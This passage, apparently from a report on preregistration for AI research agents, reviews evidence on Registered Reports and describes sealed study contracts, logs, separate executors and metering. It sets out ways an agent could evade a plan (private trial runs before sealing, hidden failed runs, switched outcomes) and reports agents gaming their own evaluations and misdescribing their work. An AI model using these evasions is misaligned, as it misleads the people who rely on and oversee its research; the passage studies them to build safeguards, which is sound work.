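Such differences are likely, because a researcher who is confident of a striking result can publish it in the usual way without waiting for reviewers to approve a plan. Guaranteed publication is most useful to someone who suspects the effect may not exist, for example because the study repeats a doubtful experiment. If Registered Reports attract more replications and riskier ideas, they will contain more null results even if the format doesn't change how anyone does research.

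Selection can also work the other way and make the format's influence on bias look smaller than it is. Chambers's format demanded high statistical power, so Registered Reports should detect more of the effects that exist, which raises their share of positive results.

Matching papers by subject removes some of these differences. O'Mahony's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, paired each of 170 Registered Reports from psychology, health and related fields with two similar standard papers. The Registered Reports again had fewer supported hypotheses. In a smaller comparison of 12 papers of each kind, O'Mahony found some signs of HARKing in the standard papers and none in the Registered Reports. But two papers on the same subject can still test hypotheses with very different chances of being true, and the thesis does not settle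 whether the Registered Report format caused the differences.

Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) measured the quality of papers instead of counting positive results. They asked 353 researchers to review pairs of papers from a set of 29 Registered Reports in psychology and neuroscience and 57 comparison papers. The Registered Reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, with the largest difference in the rigour of the methods and analysis, according to The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021). Reviewers also rated them as being as creative and novel as the other papers, according to the Association for Psychological Science (APS), although some scientists had feared that fixing a plan would make research duller.

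*Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) compared Registered Reports with other papers from the same lead authors and journals. This reduces the worry that only careful researchers use the format, although researchers may still save their best-planned projects for it. Reviewers may also recognize a Registered Report from clues in the paper and rate it more generously if they approve of the format. Researchers at the Center for Open Science, which promotes Registered Reports, led the study.

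A Registered Report's high rating for rigour could have little to do with result-blind acceptance. Expert reviewers criticise its methods while the researchers can still change them, whereas they review a standard paper only after the experiment is over. None of these comparisons can separate the benefit of early advice from the benefits of a dated plan and guaranteed publication.

### Randomized evidence

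Assigning the format at random would solve the selection problem. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) sets out a randomized trial of Registered Reports. The Center for Open Science is also coordinating randomized experiments on a smaller change, Registered Revisions (Center for Open Science, *Registered Revisions*). When reviewers ask for more data or another analysis, authors propose a plan for the extra work, and the journal can agree to publish the paper whatever that work shows. Each participating journal runs its own trial under a shared protocol (Center for Open Science, *The Registered Revisions Project*).

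These experiments should show whether a promise of publication changes how authors carry out and report the additional work, but they cannot show how it affects the choice of the original hypothesis, because authors receive the promise only after they have finished and submitted a study.

The evidence on Registered Reports was not much firmer by June 2026. A psychology conference talk that month, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), presented a systematic search for studies of the format in psychology and described the evidence as limited.

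### From scientists to agents

The findings on selection among analyses apply most directly to agents. A free choice among twelve outcomes inflates the false-positive rate by the same amount whether a cardiologist or an agent makes it. For the same reason, an agent that logs only a one-line hypothesis will probably benefit as little as an economist who registers a trial without an analysis plan. The heart trials suggest that the log entry should at least name the one outcome that will decide whether the hypothesis is supported.

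Developers can also avoid the selection problem that weakens the human studies. They can give copies of the same agent the same research questions and randomly choose which copies must file a plan, which get advice on it and which receive a result-blind reward. This would separate the three elements that Registered Reports combine. However, Brodeur and colleagues' warning about mandates applies more strongly to agents, since an agent would write its plan only because the developer required it.

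Acceptance before results influences scientists largely because they need publications to get jobs and grants. An agent has no such need, so any incentive has to come from its reward. O'Mahony found that papers with more positive findings tended to collect more citations, among Registered Reports as well as standard papers, so a scientist can still benefit from a positive result even when the journal accepted the paper before seeing it. A developer has more control than a journal because it can leave such bonuses out of the agent's reward.

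The reputational penalty for misreporting does not carry over to research agents either. Colleagues who catch a scientist misreporting a registered study may distrust that person's next paper. An agent's run usually ends when it hands in the report, and the next run starts afresh, so the score has to include a penalty for misreporting.

The cost of data may be the most important difference between the heart trials and an AI agent's experiments. Each trial had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year, so nobody could run one 20 times in private, pick the version that worked and then register a plan for it. An agent whose experiment takes ten minutes can do this in private unless the developer keeps a record of everything it runs before filing its plan.

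## How registered plans are evaded and what they cost

The most direct way to evade preregistration is to run the study first and write the plan afterwards. A registry's time stamp is only partial protection, because it records when the plan was filed but not when the data were collected. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They wanted to track which authors had registered during or after data collection, but found this infeasible. In Brodeur and colleagues' economics sample, only a minority of authors who preregistered did so before the trial began. The rest may not have seen any results when they registered, but their time stamps cannot confirm this.

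Late registration is much easier for an agent. An idea with no real effect takes 20 attempts on average to produce a false positive at the 5% level, or a little over three hours at ten minutes a run. The agent can then register that experiment, with the same data and random seed, and run it again as if for the first time. The registered run is certain to succeed because it repeats the same computation. If the registered run has to use fresh data, the chance of a false positive falls back to 5%, however many private attempts came before it. Changing the random seed alone may not be enough, because a method that suited a test set by luck will probably suit the same test set again.

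A researcher can also register several studies in advance and report only the one that worked. Each plan is genuine, but a false positive is as likely among 20 registered tests as among 20 unregistered ones. Claesen and colleagues do not count how often this happens. The closest case in their sample is a paper whose plans had so many versions and partial updates that they could not tell which were final. Maziarz cites a related 2023 finding by van den Akker and colleagues that in about half of preregistered psychology experiments, researchers did not report every hypothesis they had registered.

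Abandoning a registered study wastes a study's worth of participants for a psychologist, but only a few minutes of computing for an agent. However, while scientists can choose among several registries, a developer can make an agent file everything in one and then count the tests there.

### Vague plans

A plan can also leave important choices open, sometimes because its author never noticed them. Claesen and colleagues excluded seven of 38 plans because they lacked basic detail. Six of those seven did not describe the statistical analysis, and three gave no sample size. All seven plans that followed a template were clear enough to check.

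A vague plan also makes a study look more faithful to the plan than it was. When a plan was compatible with several analyses, Claesen and colleagues gave the researchers the benefit of the doubt and recorded no deviation. They cite a review of 20 preregistered gambling studies in which Heirene and colleagues could not judge 40.6% of the items they tried to compare, because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, lacked detail.

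Even careful researchers can leave choices out of a preregistration because they don't realize they are making them. Maziarz describes how Van Drimmelen and colleagues observed a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands, where the trial's researchers made some decisions without considering that there were alternatives.

This evasion should be harder for an agent, because a developer can require the plan to include analysis code that runs. Code that excludes outliers, for example, has to define an outlier. Without that requirement, agents often write vague plans too. In the immigration study, Claude Code left decision rules out of its plans. Even when a plan includes code, the code settles only the questions its author foresaw, and it may fail or give nonsense when the data arrive in an unexpected form.

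### Switched outcomes

Medicine has the best counts of outcome switching, which means reporting different measures from those in the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes, but 58 of the 67 trials broke it. The trial reports correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial.

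These figures count discrepancies whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Goldacre and colleagues treated a change as correct reporting if the trial's authors declared it, and they did not judge whether undeclared changes made a treatment look better. They cite a systematic review that comes closer to measuring bias. Eight of its studies checked how switching affected statistical significance and found that it favoured significant outcomes in half the trials.

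Exposing a switched outcome did not reliably lead to a correction. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

An agent has more opportunity to switch outcomes than a clinical researcher, because a single training run can log dozens of measures with no extra work. But the switch should be harder to hide. The *COMPare* team needed between one and seven hours to assess each trial, partly because papers and protocols described the same outcome in different words. If an agent must register each measure under a fixed name, a program can compare the plan with the report in seconds. This comparison doesn't detect changes to the code that computes the measure, so the developer has to lock the code as well as the name.

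### Undisclosed deviations

Papers also depart from their plans on points other than outcomes. Claesen and colleagues excluded the plans they could not check, then compared 27 studies with their plans on six points, including the hypothesis, sample size, exclusion criteria and analysis. Two studies followed their plans throughout, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 left at least one deviation undisclosed. Maziarz mistakenly reports that only 7% of the studies deviated, when 7% is the share that did not.

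The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and to the rules for excluding data (12 studies). Both can change a result, but Claesen and colleagues treated all deviations alike, including trivial ones. Their example of good practice is a team that planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake and said so. When Claesen and colleagues asked authors about the discrepancies, some blamed suggestions from reviewers, and others had thought the details too routine to mention. These replies led Claesen and colleagues to change 9% of their assessments.

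The sample was small and came from the first years of preregistration in psychology, but later work found the same problem. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues compared the plans and papers for 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed deviations, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusions.

Excluding a run is probably the easiest deviation for an agent to hide. Training runs crash for ordinary reasons, so an agent can call a run with a poor score "failed" and drop it without leaving a trace in the paper. If the log is complete and the agent cannot edit it, the missing run is easier to find than a participant whom a psychologist quietly left out. However, the log does not show why the agent excluded the run.

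### A retracted paper about rigour

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported unusually reliable psychology findings in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They had tested 16 effects, and 86% of their replications succeeded, according to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). They credited large samples, preregistration and other careful practices, and stated that all of their analyses were preregistered.

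For a statistics blog post titled *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, Jessica (2023) searched the project's public files for the plan. One file from 2018 described an analysis that appeared in the paper's appendix, and another from 2019 listed exploratory analyses that did not appear in the paper. Neither seemed to describe the main analysis of replicability. The notebooks containing that analysis were added about a year later.

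Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, explain that the project's registered plan was to test whether merely investigating an effect makes it shrink in later studies. The project found no support for this "decline effect". The article put most of these null results in the supplement and led with a replication rate whose definition nobody had registered. The rate counted a replication as successful if the result was significant in the predicted direction, and it included teams' replications of their own findings.

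The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites the false statements about preregistration and the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The executive director of the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration, co-wrote the paper. Jessica (2024), a reviewer in the journal's investigation, reports in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the investigation took more than seven months.

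Critics could prove the switch from the dated files, but they read them only after publication. Until then, the statement that a plan existed had been accepted on its own. An agent can easily write such a statement, and Siow and colleagues' audit showed that agents often misdescribe their own work. A developer can instead have a separate program compare the plan with the report and write the paper's statement about the plan.

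### Weak theories and invalid tests

Some critics think preregistration would achieve little even if every researcher followed the plan exactly. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. Suppose a researcher predicts an experiment's outcome at random and happens to be right. We can infer nothing about the next experiment from that success, and filing the prediction in advance would not change that. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead to better theories.

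The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers answered an early version of their paper sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*. He agrees that preregistration does not compensate for a weak theory, but defends it for the narrower purpose of stopping researchers from using the same data to find a hypothesis and then test it. He argues that strong theory does not remove that danger, since astrophysicists have strong theories and still hide parts of their data from the analysts. By his account, only a robot that had assigned a probability to every possible hypothesis beforehand, and then saw unselected data, could do without such protection.

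Unlike that robot, the commercial research agents in Liu's experiments searched through models and then were overconfident in the ones they chose.

Donkin and Szollosi reply in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that it does not matter when someone thought of an idea. Existing data can still be a hard test of an explanation invented after an experiment, if the explanation implies something beyond the facts it was meant to explain. They add that a researcher's preferences also shape the choice of question and the design, before any plan is written. Both points seem right, and the second applies to agents that write their own plans. But the first depends on someone checking the further implications, and an agent that stops at its first satisfying explanation has not checked them.

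The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* rejects the compromise of improving theory and preregistration together, arguing that in practice effort spent on one takes away from the other. This objection is weaker for agents because they can write a plan in minutes, but rewarding good plans could still draw training away from good ideas.

Berna Devezer, who co-wrote the critique of the retracted paper, objects on statistical grounds. She and her colleagues argue that data can sometimes be used twice and that exploratory work doesn't imply poor statistics. The 20-test example supports them. If an agent picks the most impressive result and corrects for all 20 tests, the correction still works even though the agent used the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it.

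An agent can follow a fixed plan perfectly and still run an invalid test. Suppose a plan compares two language models on 1,000 questions, has each model answer every question five times, and treats the results as 5,000 independent observations. If each model gives the same answer all five times, there are only 1,000 independent observations. The planned analysis then understates the standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 38% of the time.

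*The torture of straw men*, a reply to Devezer and colleagues, argues that reformers had made claims similar to the ones being criticized, but not the same. The criticism does not refute the milder claim that researchers should not use data twice without saying so and correcting for it. That correction requires an honest count of the tests. A complete log of an agent's runs could provide this count without an advance plan, but only for choices recorded in the log.

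### What a plan lets others judge

Daniël Lakens, another psychologist, gives the most useful answer to both groups of critics, which Maziarz summarises. It draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, meaning one that a false claim would probably fail. A single test at the 5% level is fairly severe, because a false claim fails it 95% of the time. Reporting the best of 20 tests is much less severe, because a false claim then fails only 36% of the time. A dated plan lets readers tell whether a reported result came from a single planned test or was the best of 20.

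On this view, preregistration shows other people how good a test was without improving the test itself. Lakens therefore accepts that a registered study may rest on a poor theory or a faulty analysis. A reader who sees the plan for 5,000 observations can spot the mistake before anyone runs the experiment. Lakens also accepts that there are other ways to prevent bias, such as reporting each decision as it is made.

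Mark Rubin, a critic of preregistration, replies that researchers can demonstrate their integrity in other ways, so readers need not know which decisions came before the data. This reply is weaker for agents, because a scientist's colleagues and past work may provide evidence of integrity, while an agent's run provides little beyond its files.

### Pre-hacking

Maziarz's own objection applies even if every plan is complete and every researcher follows it. Results often depend on small, defensible choices of design and analysis. One study he cites counted nearly 7,000 ways to analyse a brain-imaging experiment. Researchers who know their field can guess which choices will favour the result they want, and register those. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking", or preregistered p-hacking. For example, a drug company can compare its product with a plain sugar pill instead of a placebo that imitates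 the drug's side effects, which may make the drug look better.

Negative results can also be favoured, because journals prefer novelty. Once several papers have reported an effect, a paper that contradicts them becomes easier to publish. Teams then have reason to register designs that differ from earlier ones in the hope of a different answer. Each study is sound by itself, but the field as a whole is trying one analysis after another.

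A single agent could do what Maziarz describes a whole field doing. It may have learned from its training data which benchmarks and baselines make a method look good, and it can check with a few private runs. Similarly, the AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easy benchmarks in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Registering that choice would have made it look more respectable without making it fairer.

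Maziarz's argument depends on researchers having something to gain from a particular result. A developer can remove that gain with a result-blind reward, as long as whoever scores the plan doesn't give extra credit for surprise. Maziarz also mentions multiverse analysis as a remedy, in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and report all of them. This is practical for agents because they can run extra analyses with little effort. It helps less with the choice of experiment, since each new design may need new data.

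### Fit with machine-learning research

In a column for *AI Magazine*, Gundersen considers whether Registered Reports suit AI research. He found that none of the 20 top-ranked AI journals offered them. He points out that the format does not suit theoretical work or experiments meant to find a hypothesis. Reviewing the plan also delays the experiment, and a rival may publish the same idea in the meantime. Most AI conferences have one deadline and one round of review, which leaves no time to approve a plan and then wait for results.

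Gundersen nevertheless concludes that he cannot make a case against the format. He cites a survey in which 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental, and several studies that failed to confirm published advances in recommender systems and other areas. His practical objections mostly concern human reviewers and the conference calendar. Inside a developer's own system, another model or a program can review an agent's plan within minutes, though this review may be worse than an expert's.

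Preregistration still limits exploration. Much of machine learning consists of trying things to see what works, and requiring an approved hypothesis for every run would either stop this or fill the registry with invented hypotheses. Agents need a way to explore openly and then register the experiments whose results they want others to rely on.

### When following the plan gives the wrong answer

A fixed plan does the most harm when it contains a mistake. Suppose an agent registers a plan to compare an old and a new way of training a model to solve mathematics problems, using the share of answers that a script marks correct. Halfway through, the agent notices that the script accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5".

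Both methods actually solve 70% of the problems. But the script marks decimal answers wrong, and the old method writes 10% of its correct answers as decimals while the new one writes 30%, so they score 63% and 49%. An agent that follows the plan will report that the new method is 14 percentage points worse. With 1,000 problems per method, that difference is far too large to be due to chance, and more data would only make the wrong answer look more certain. If the agent instead fixes the script, rescores every saved answer from both methods and reports the old and new figures together, readers learn that the methods are equally good and why the first figures were wrong.

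Claesen and colleagues say that strictly following a flawed plan is bad statistical judgement. Lakens defends deviations that make a conclusion more valid, such as those prompted by mistakes in the plan, unforeseen events or data that violate a test's assumptions. One journal told the *COMPare* team that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but the team already accepted any change that the authors declared.

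If an agent finds a fault in its script by feeding it made-up answers, before it knows which method is ahead, the results have no influence on the repair and the false-positive rate of a valid test stays at 5%. Rubin objects that a plan helps readers judge a test's severity only if it allows no deviations, and Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* describes a similar view, that any departure from the plan makes the p-value incorrect. Both views are too strict for this kind of repair, though Rubin's concern is justified when the agent looked for the fault because the new method was losing.

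The second case can mislead readers even when every repair is correct. Suppose faults favour the old method as often as the new one, but the agent investigates only when the new method does badly. It will fix the faults that hurt the new method and leave those that help it, so its reports as a whole will favour the new method. Psychonomic Society's *You must tug that thread* makes the related argument that scientists willing to hide extra analyses will also ignore signs that the data are faulty. Running the same tests on the script whatever the results would remove this bias.

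A reward that deducts points for every departure from the plan can make the problem worse, because the agent scores higher by leaving the script alone and reporting the false difference. Scoring declared changes as correct, as Goldacre and colleagues did, removes that penalty, but it would give full marks to an agent that openly replaced a disappointing measure with a more favorable one. Developers therefore need rules for which changes are acceptable and a record of what the agent had seen when it made them.

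## Fixing an agent's plan before it runs and checking it afterwards

A plan gives little protection if the agent can rewrite it unnoticed, or if nobody compares it with the finished work. Several systems from 2026 guard against both with a similar procedure. The agent drafts a plan and a person approves it. Software then seals the plan by computing its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. After the experiments, a checker compares the record of what ran with the sealed plan, and the agent may claim only what the plan and the completed runs support.

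Waks and Glocker work this procedure out in detail for research done entirely on computers. They call the approved plan a study contract.

### What a study contract fixes

Suppose an agent plans to compare an old and a new way of training a model. It will run each method 12 times with different random seeds (numbers that determine a run's random choices), for a total of 24 jobs. Its contract would state the question, the exact data, the two methods, the metric and decision rule, the 24 expected jobs, the evidence each claim needs, who approved the plan, and which changes the agent may make along the way. The agent can read the contract and propose a new version, but any edit to the approved version cancels the approval.

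The approval also covers the software that turns the plan into jobs, since an agent could otherwise leave the plan untouched and run something else. The contract must also specify which settings are part of the science. For example, changing the batch size, the number of examples a model processes in each training step, can change how the model learns, even though it looks like an engineering detail.

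The list of expected jobs keeps failures from being left out of the results. If 20 of the 24 jobs succeed, the final record must still account for all 24. If the agent retries a failed job, the record shows another attempt at the same job rather than an extra job. Including failures can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the old method finishes all 12 runs with an average accuracy of 80%. The new method finishes eight runs with an average of 82%, and its other four break down, each with 50% accuracy. Among the 20 successful runs, the new method is two points better. With the breakdowns included, it averages (8 × 82 + 4 × 50)/12 ≈ 71%, about nine points worse than the old method.

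Waks and Glocker require the contract to settle in advance how to treat missing results. They do not require an average over all 24 jobs, which is sensible because a job lost to a power cut is no evidence against either method. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of neural-network design in which agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, suggests that accounting for every run is practical. Its public record covers 482 runs over 36 days, including 31 that failed or were killed. The rules allowed a repeat only after an infrastructure failure, never because a result looked wrong.

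Each claim in a study contract is labeled with the population, task, data, comparison, metric and site it covers, and a checker compares these labels with the evidence. If all the data came from one hospital, the agent could report how the method performed on that hospital's data, but not that it works across hospitals. A person can waive some of the required evidence if the claim is narrowed.

A person must also approve the plan, the use of the data and the release of the report. The agent can prepare these requests, but the person has to confirm them through a channel the agent cannot access, and typing "yes" in a chat does not count. When Waks and Glocker audited 14 kinds of unauthorised action, the system refused 11, and the audit never reached the other three. The step that controls the release of reports was still a prototype.

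Approval is more useful if the approver has not seen the results. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a social-science system that hides the estimates from the lead researcher until they have chosen the question and approved the method.

### Why a reviewer needs the plan as well as the output

Two studies can produce identical files that lack a test on a second dataset, even though one study's contract required that test and the other's made it optional. The same claim is then acceptable only in the study where the test was optional. A reviewer who sees only the files has to treat both studies alike. Waks and Glocker point out that a more capable reviewer would have the same problem, because the missing fact is in the contract. The reviewer's best option may be to decline to decide.

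They also ran a small diagnostic, writing eight study packages and making a copy of each with one fault. Eighteen language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged all 16 packages, one at a time, without the approved contracts. Each model could report a fault, call the package clean or abstain.

| Fault in the altered package | Judges that flagged it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Executed setup no longer matches the approved one | 18 |
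| Compared methods got unequal seeds, budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim goes beyond the data | 17 |
| Files needed to reconstruct the study are incomplete | 17 |
| The work that ran differs from the approved work | 16 |
| A file does not match its recorded hash | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split | 2 |
| A required file of results is missing | 1 |

The judges did well when a package contradicted itself, partly because some packages still contained approval records and hashes. They did badly when something was missing, and cases with a missing data split or results file made up 33 of the 40 altered cases they failed to flag.

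A simple program that had the approved contracts caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Waks and Glocker caution that this does not make the program a better reviewer, because they also gave it the specific rule for each fault. They wrote the packages themselves, and the 144 judgments are not independent tests because they consist of 18 opinions on each of the same eight faults. They have not yet run a fair comparison, in which the judges and the program get the same information. Their prompt may also have lowered the judges' scores, because it listed missing splits and missing files as faults to look for but included an instruction to abstain if a package held too little information.

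No judge called an altered package clean, so the diagnostic does not show that judges confidently approve bad studies. But in 69 of the 144 judgments on clean packages, the judge abstained or gave no usable answer. Treating such responses as passes will let most missing-file faults through, while treating them as failures will block nearly half of the sound studies.

### Checking claims in practice

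Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built a working version for brain imaging. The agent turns a question into a plan, and the software seals the plan before reading any outcome data. Fixed code then runs the analysis and applies up to five checks, which cover the number of tests, differences between scanning sites, statistical power, agreement among alternative analyses, and replication in another group of people. The agent writes only the summary, and the software removes any number in it that differs from the record.

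CONFIRM uses the largest of three test counts: the number declared in the plan, the number in the agent's log and the number the code actually fitted. An agent that declares one test after logging 20 must therefore meet the stricter threshold for 20 tests. The wording of the claim depends on which checks the result passes. A result that passes the checks on test count and scanning sites is called "discovery support", one that also passes the replication check is called "replicated support", and only one that passes all five checks is called "confirmed".

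CONFIRM wrongly supported at most 3% of 150 deliberately flawed claims, compared with 23–38% for other methods, including language-model judges. This difference is partly due to the test's design, because Wei and colleagues created the flaws to violate the requirements that CONFIRM checks. CONFIRM also accepted at most 61% of the claims that published research supports, so a developer who rewarded agents for accepted claims would withhold reward from many sound ones.

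*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, Brain Researcher, which gives each finished claim one of six labels, such as "accepted", "qualified" or "blocked". One hypothesis was that schizophrenia affects connections between brain networks more than connections within them. The data supported it in all comparisons using two of the four connectivity measures, and in none using the other two. The system labeled the claim "qualified", with those conditions attached.

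An agent initially counted every significant difference as support, even when it was in the opposite direction to the prediction, so the hypothesis seemed to hold almost everywhere. The automated review missed this, but a human reviewer found it by reading the code and results. Chen and colleagues then added an automatic check of direction. The system had not sealed the plan in this case, so the episode is evidence only about review after a run.

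The code that checks the results can also depart from the plan. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), the registered rule required a result to pass a threshold in both families of language model, but the program reported success if any single result passed. Both rules happened to give the same answer. A developer could catch such a mismatch by testing the code on made-up results that should fail, then sealing it with the plan.

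### What an agent should register

The template in Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* is for people who study agents, but most of its fields also apply to agents that do research, because both kinds of study involve many choices that take little effort to change. To show how much those choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an arbitrary number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from the reverse of anchoring to a stronger effect than people usually show, so a plan that left these settings open would allow almost any conclusion.

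The right-hand column below adapts the template to research agents, using parts of the study contract.

| Field | Vaccaro's template | Version for a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, settings and computing limits of the models under study | The same, plus the version and instructions of the research agent |
| Materials | Full text of every prompt | Prompts, data version and analysis code under one seal |
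| Decision rule | Main outcome, statistical test and threshold | The same, as code that returns a verdict |
| AI judges | Version, prompt and handling of disagreements | The same, with a judge the agent cannot change |
| Exclusions | Rules for malformed or refused answers | The same, plus rules for crashes and retries |
| Scope of testing | Every model and prompt variant to be tested and reported | A numbered list of expected jobs |
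| Claims | Confirmatory or exploratory | The same, plus the widest claim each result may support |
| Earlier trials | How many prompts and models the researcher tried, and whether results shaped the hypothesis | A count from a log the agent cannot edit |
| Start of data collection | Researcher's statement that it has not begun | Time stamp from a system outside the agent's control |

The last two rows change the most. Vaccaro accepts that a researcher can lie about earlier trials, but expects the record to make lying riskier, partly because the researcher's reputation is at stake. That deterrent does not work on an agent, so its developer needs a log of earlier trials instead of the agent's promise.

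Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but Vaccaro argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from trying many versions. This argument is convincing only if the plan also reveals or prevents those attempts, which a preregistration form cannot do by itself.

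### A public registry and an open tool

A developer's private log can show how many tests one agent ran, but not how many agents elsewhere tested the same idea. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes a central, public and machine-readable hypothesis registry, which could provide the second count. Each agent's software would submit entries automatically, so skipping registration would take a deliberate act.

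Duplicate tests are likely because language models tend to propose similar ideas. In the same paper, 12 models proposed new hypotheses based on materials-science papers. The effective number of distinct ideas in ten hypotheses rose only from 2.9 when they all came from one model to 3.6 when they came from ten different models. If 20 laboratories each let an agent test the same false hypothesis once, the chance of at least one false positive is again 64%, even if every agent follows its plan. Readers would learn of the other 19 tests only from a shared registry.

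The proposal would also use the registry's entries to train later agents. Published papers rarely describe failures, and the paper cites a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists. For training, the registry would need to include results as well as hypotheses. The paper concedes that it would be hard to get developers to agree on one registry and use it.

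*Introducing Science Superpowers*, a blog post by the company K-Dense, describes a free set of instruction files that tell an agent to preregister its work. The agent loads the files when a session starts. It may not open the dataset until the user has approved a precise question that the data could answer either way. It then writes down its hypotheses, planned analysis, prediction and decision rule, and saves them in git, a system that keeps dated versions of files. It must label any analysis outside the plan as exploratory.

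K-Dense reports no test of whether agents obey these instructions. Claude Code neglected its own decision rules in the immigration study, which is a reason to doubt that they do. The agent also makes the dated entry itself, and git lets whoever saves a version set its date.

### Trial runs before the seal

A trustworthy seal proves that a plan existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but it cannot rule out an earlier trial run. An agent can try several versions in private, find one that succeeds by luck, and then seal a plan for that version with an accurate date.

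Several AI studies from 2026, whose experiments were as easy to rerun as an agent's, show how little a seal proves. *ContextEcho* (2026) released hashes for 15 registration documents, but its appendix notes that these show only that the documents are intact. The evidence that the plans came before the data is the dates written in them. *Layered Mutability* acknowledges that a date in a private repository rests only on the researchers' word, and proposes using a public time-stamping service in future.

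*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) has stronger evidence that the rules were set before the run. One run began 18 seconds after the researchers committed the rules, and its log contains the exact version used. To fake the order, they would have had to fabricate hours of run records. But this proves only that the rules came before that run, and there could have been an earlier one.

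In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), the program could not start without a registration record, but the researchers ran a pilot of 48 episodes 58 seconds before they froze the files. They describe the pilot as a check of the mechanics and report that only one sentence of documentation changed afterwards. For *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), the researchers froze their plan after seeing estimates from an earlier round. Readers can take this into account because both teams disclosed it, but the frozen files alone would not have revealed it.

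### Withheld data, separate executors and metered computing

One remedy is to release the data only after the agent has fixed its plan. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), code blocked access to the later test sets unless the researchers had committed the preregistration and left it unchanged, and they opened each set once. Under the same rule, an agent could still run private trials on other data, but it could not choose a plan for how well that plan did on the hidden test set.

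This uses up a dataset for every test, and someone other than the agent has to hold the key. Public benchmarks are poorly suited because the agent's model may have been trained on them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) instead proposes registering an analysis for an unreleased language model, which rules out trial runs on that model.

Results also have to stay hidden during the experiment. The plan for *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) was to withhold all results until 60 models had finished training, but the software evaluated each model as it finished, so the researchers saw outcomes before the final verdict. They report no change to the protocol in response.

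A second remedy is to let the agent request experiments but have a separate system run them. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), agents order measurements from a simulated laboratory, and only the laboratory can write the list of jobs. It does not measure the same design twice, so an agent cannot repeat a measurement until it gets a lucky value. Similarly, *Athanor* (2026), which is for agents that train language models, automatically records the job, data and code version that produced each saved model.

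Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, provide some evidence that separating evaluation from the agent being evaluated helps. When agents computed their own scores in a pilot, they gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting only a favourable part of the test set. In the main experiment, a separate agent scored the work on hidden test data, and other agents audited the runs for cheating and flagged none. The auditors had caught every known case from the pilot, so they were probably not just missing the cheating. But Zhong and colleagues had also repaired the data splits and evaluation scripts, which may explain part of the improvement.

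A separate executor has information only about the jobs it receives. If the agent has its own computer for writing and testing code, it can run small trials there without sending them to the executor.

Metering, the third remedy, limits the total computing the agent can use. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a layer outside the agent that charges every job to a project budget and limits how long each job may run. Metering requires no knowledge of the experiment, but this also means it cannot distinguish a registered run from a trial. A plan of 24 ten-minute jobs needs four hours. If the developer allows five, the agent has time for six unregistered runs, and when there is no effect, the chance of at least one false positive among them is 26%. The agent could fit more trials into the extra hour if each were shorter.

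Withholding data is the strongest of the three methods where fresh data exist, because private trials then do no harm and nobody has to count them. Some experiments, such as a simulation that the agent can rerun at will, have nothing to withhold. For these, the developer needs an executor that logs every run, and can use the count to set a stricter threshold, as CONFIRM does. A meter then provides a cross-check, because if the machines used more computing time than the logged jobs explain, the agent probably ran something unlogged.

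## Stopping rules and permitted changes of plan

Even when every run is logged, an agent can get a false positive from a single registered experiment by choosing when to stop it. Statisticians call this optional stopping. A plan therefore needs a stopping rule, and it also needs a rule for changes, because an agent often has good reason to alter an experiment partway through. Several methods allow early stopping or changes of plan without raising the false-positive rate, though most of them make real effects harder to detect.

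### Adding seeds until the method wins

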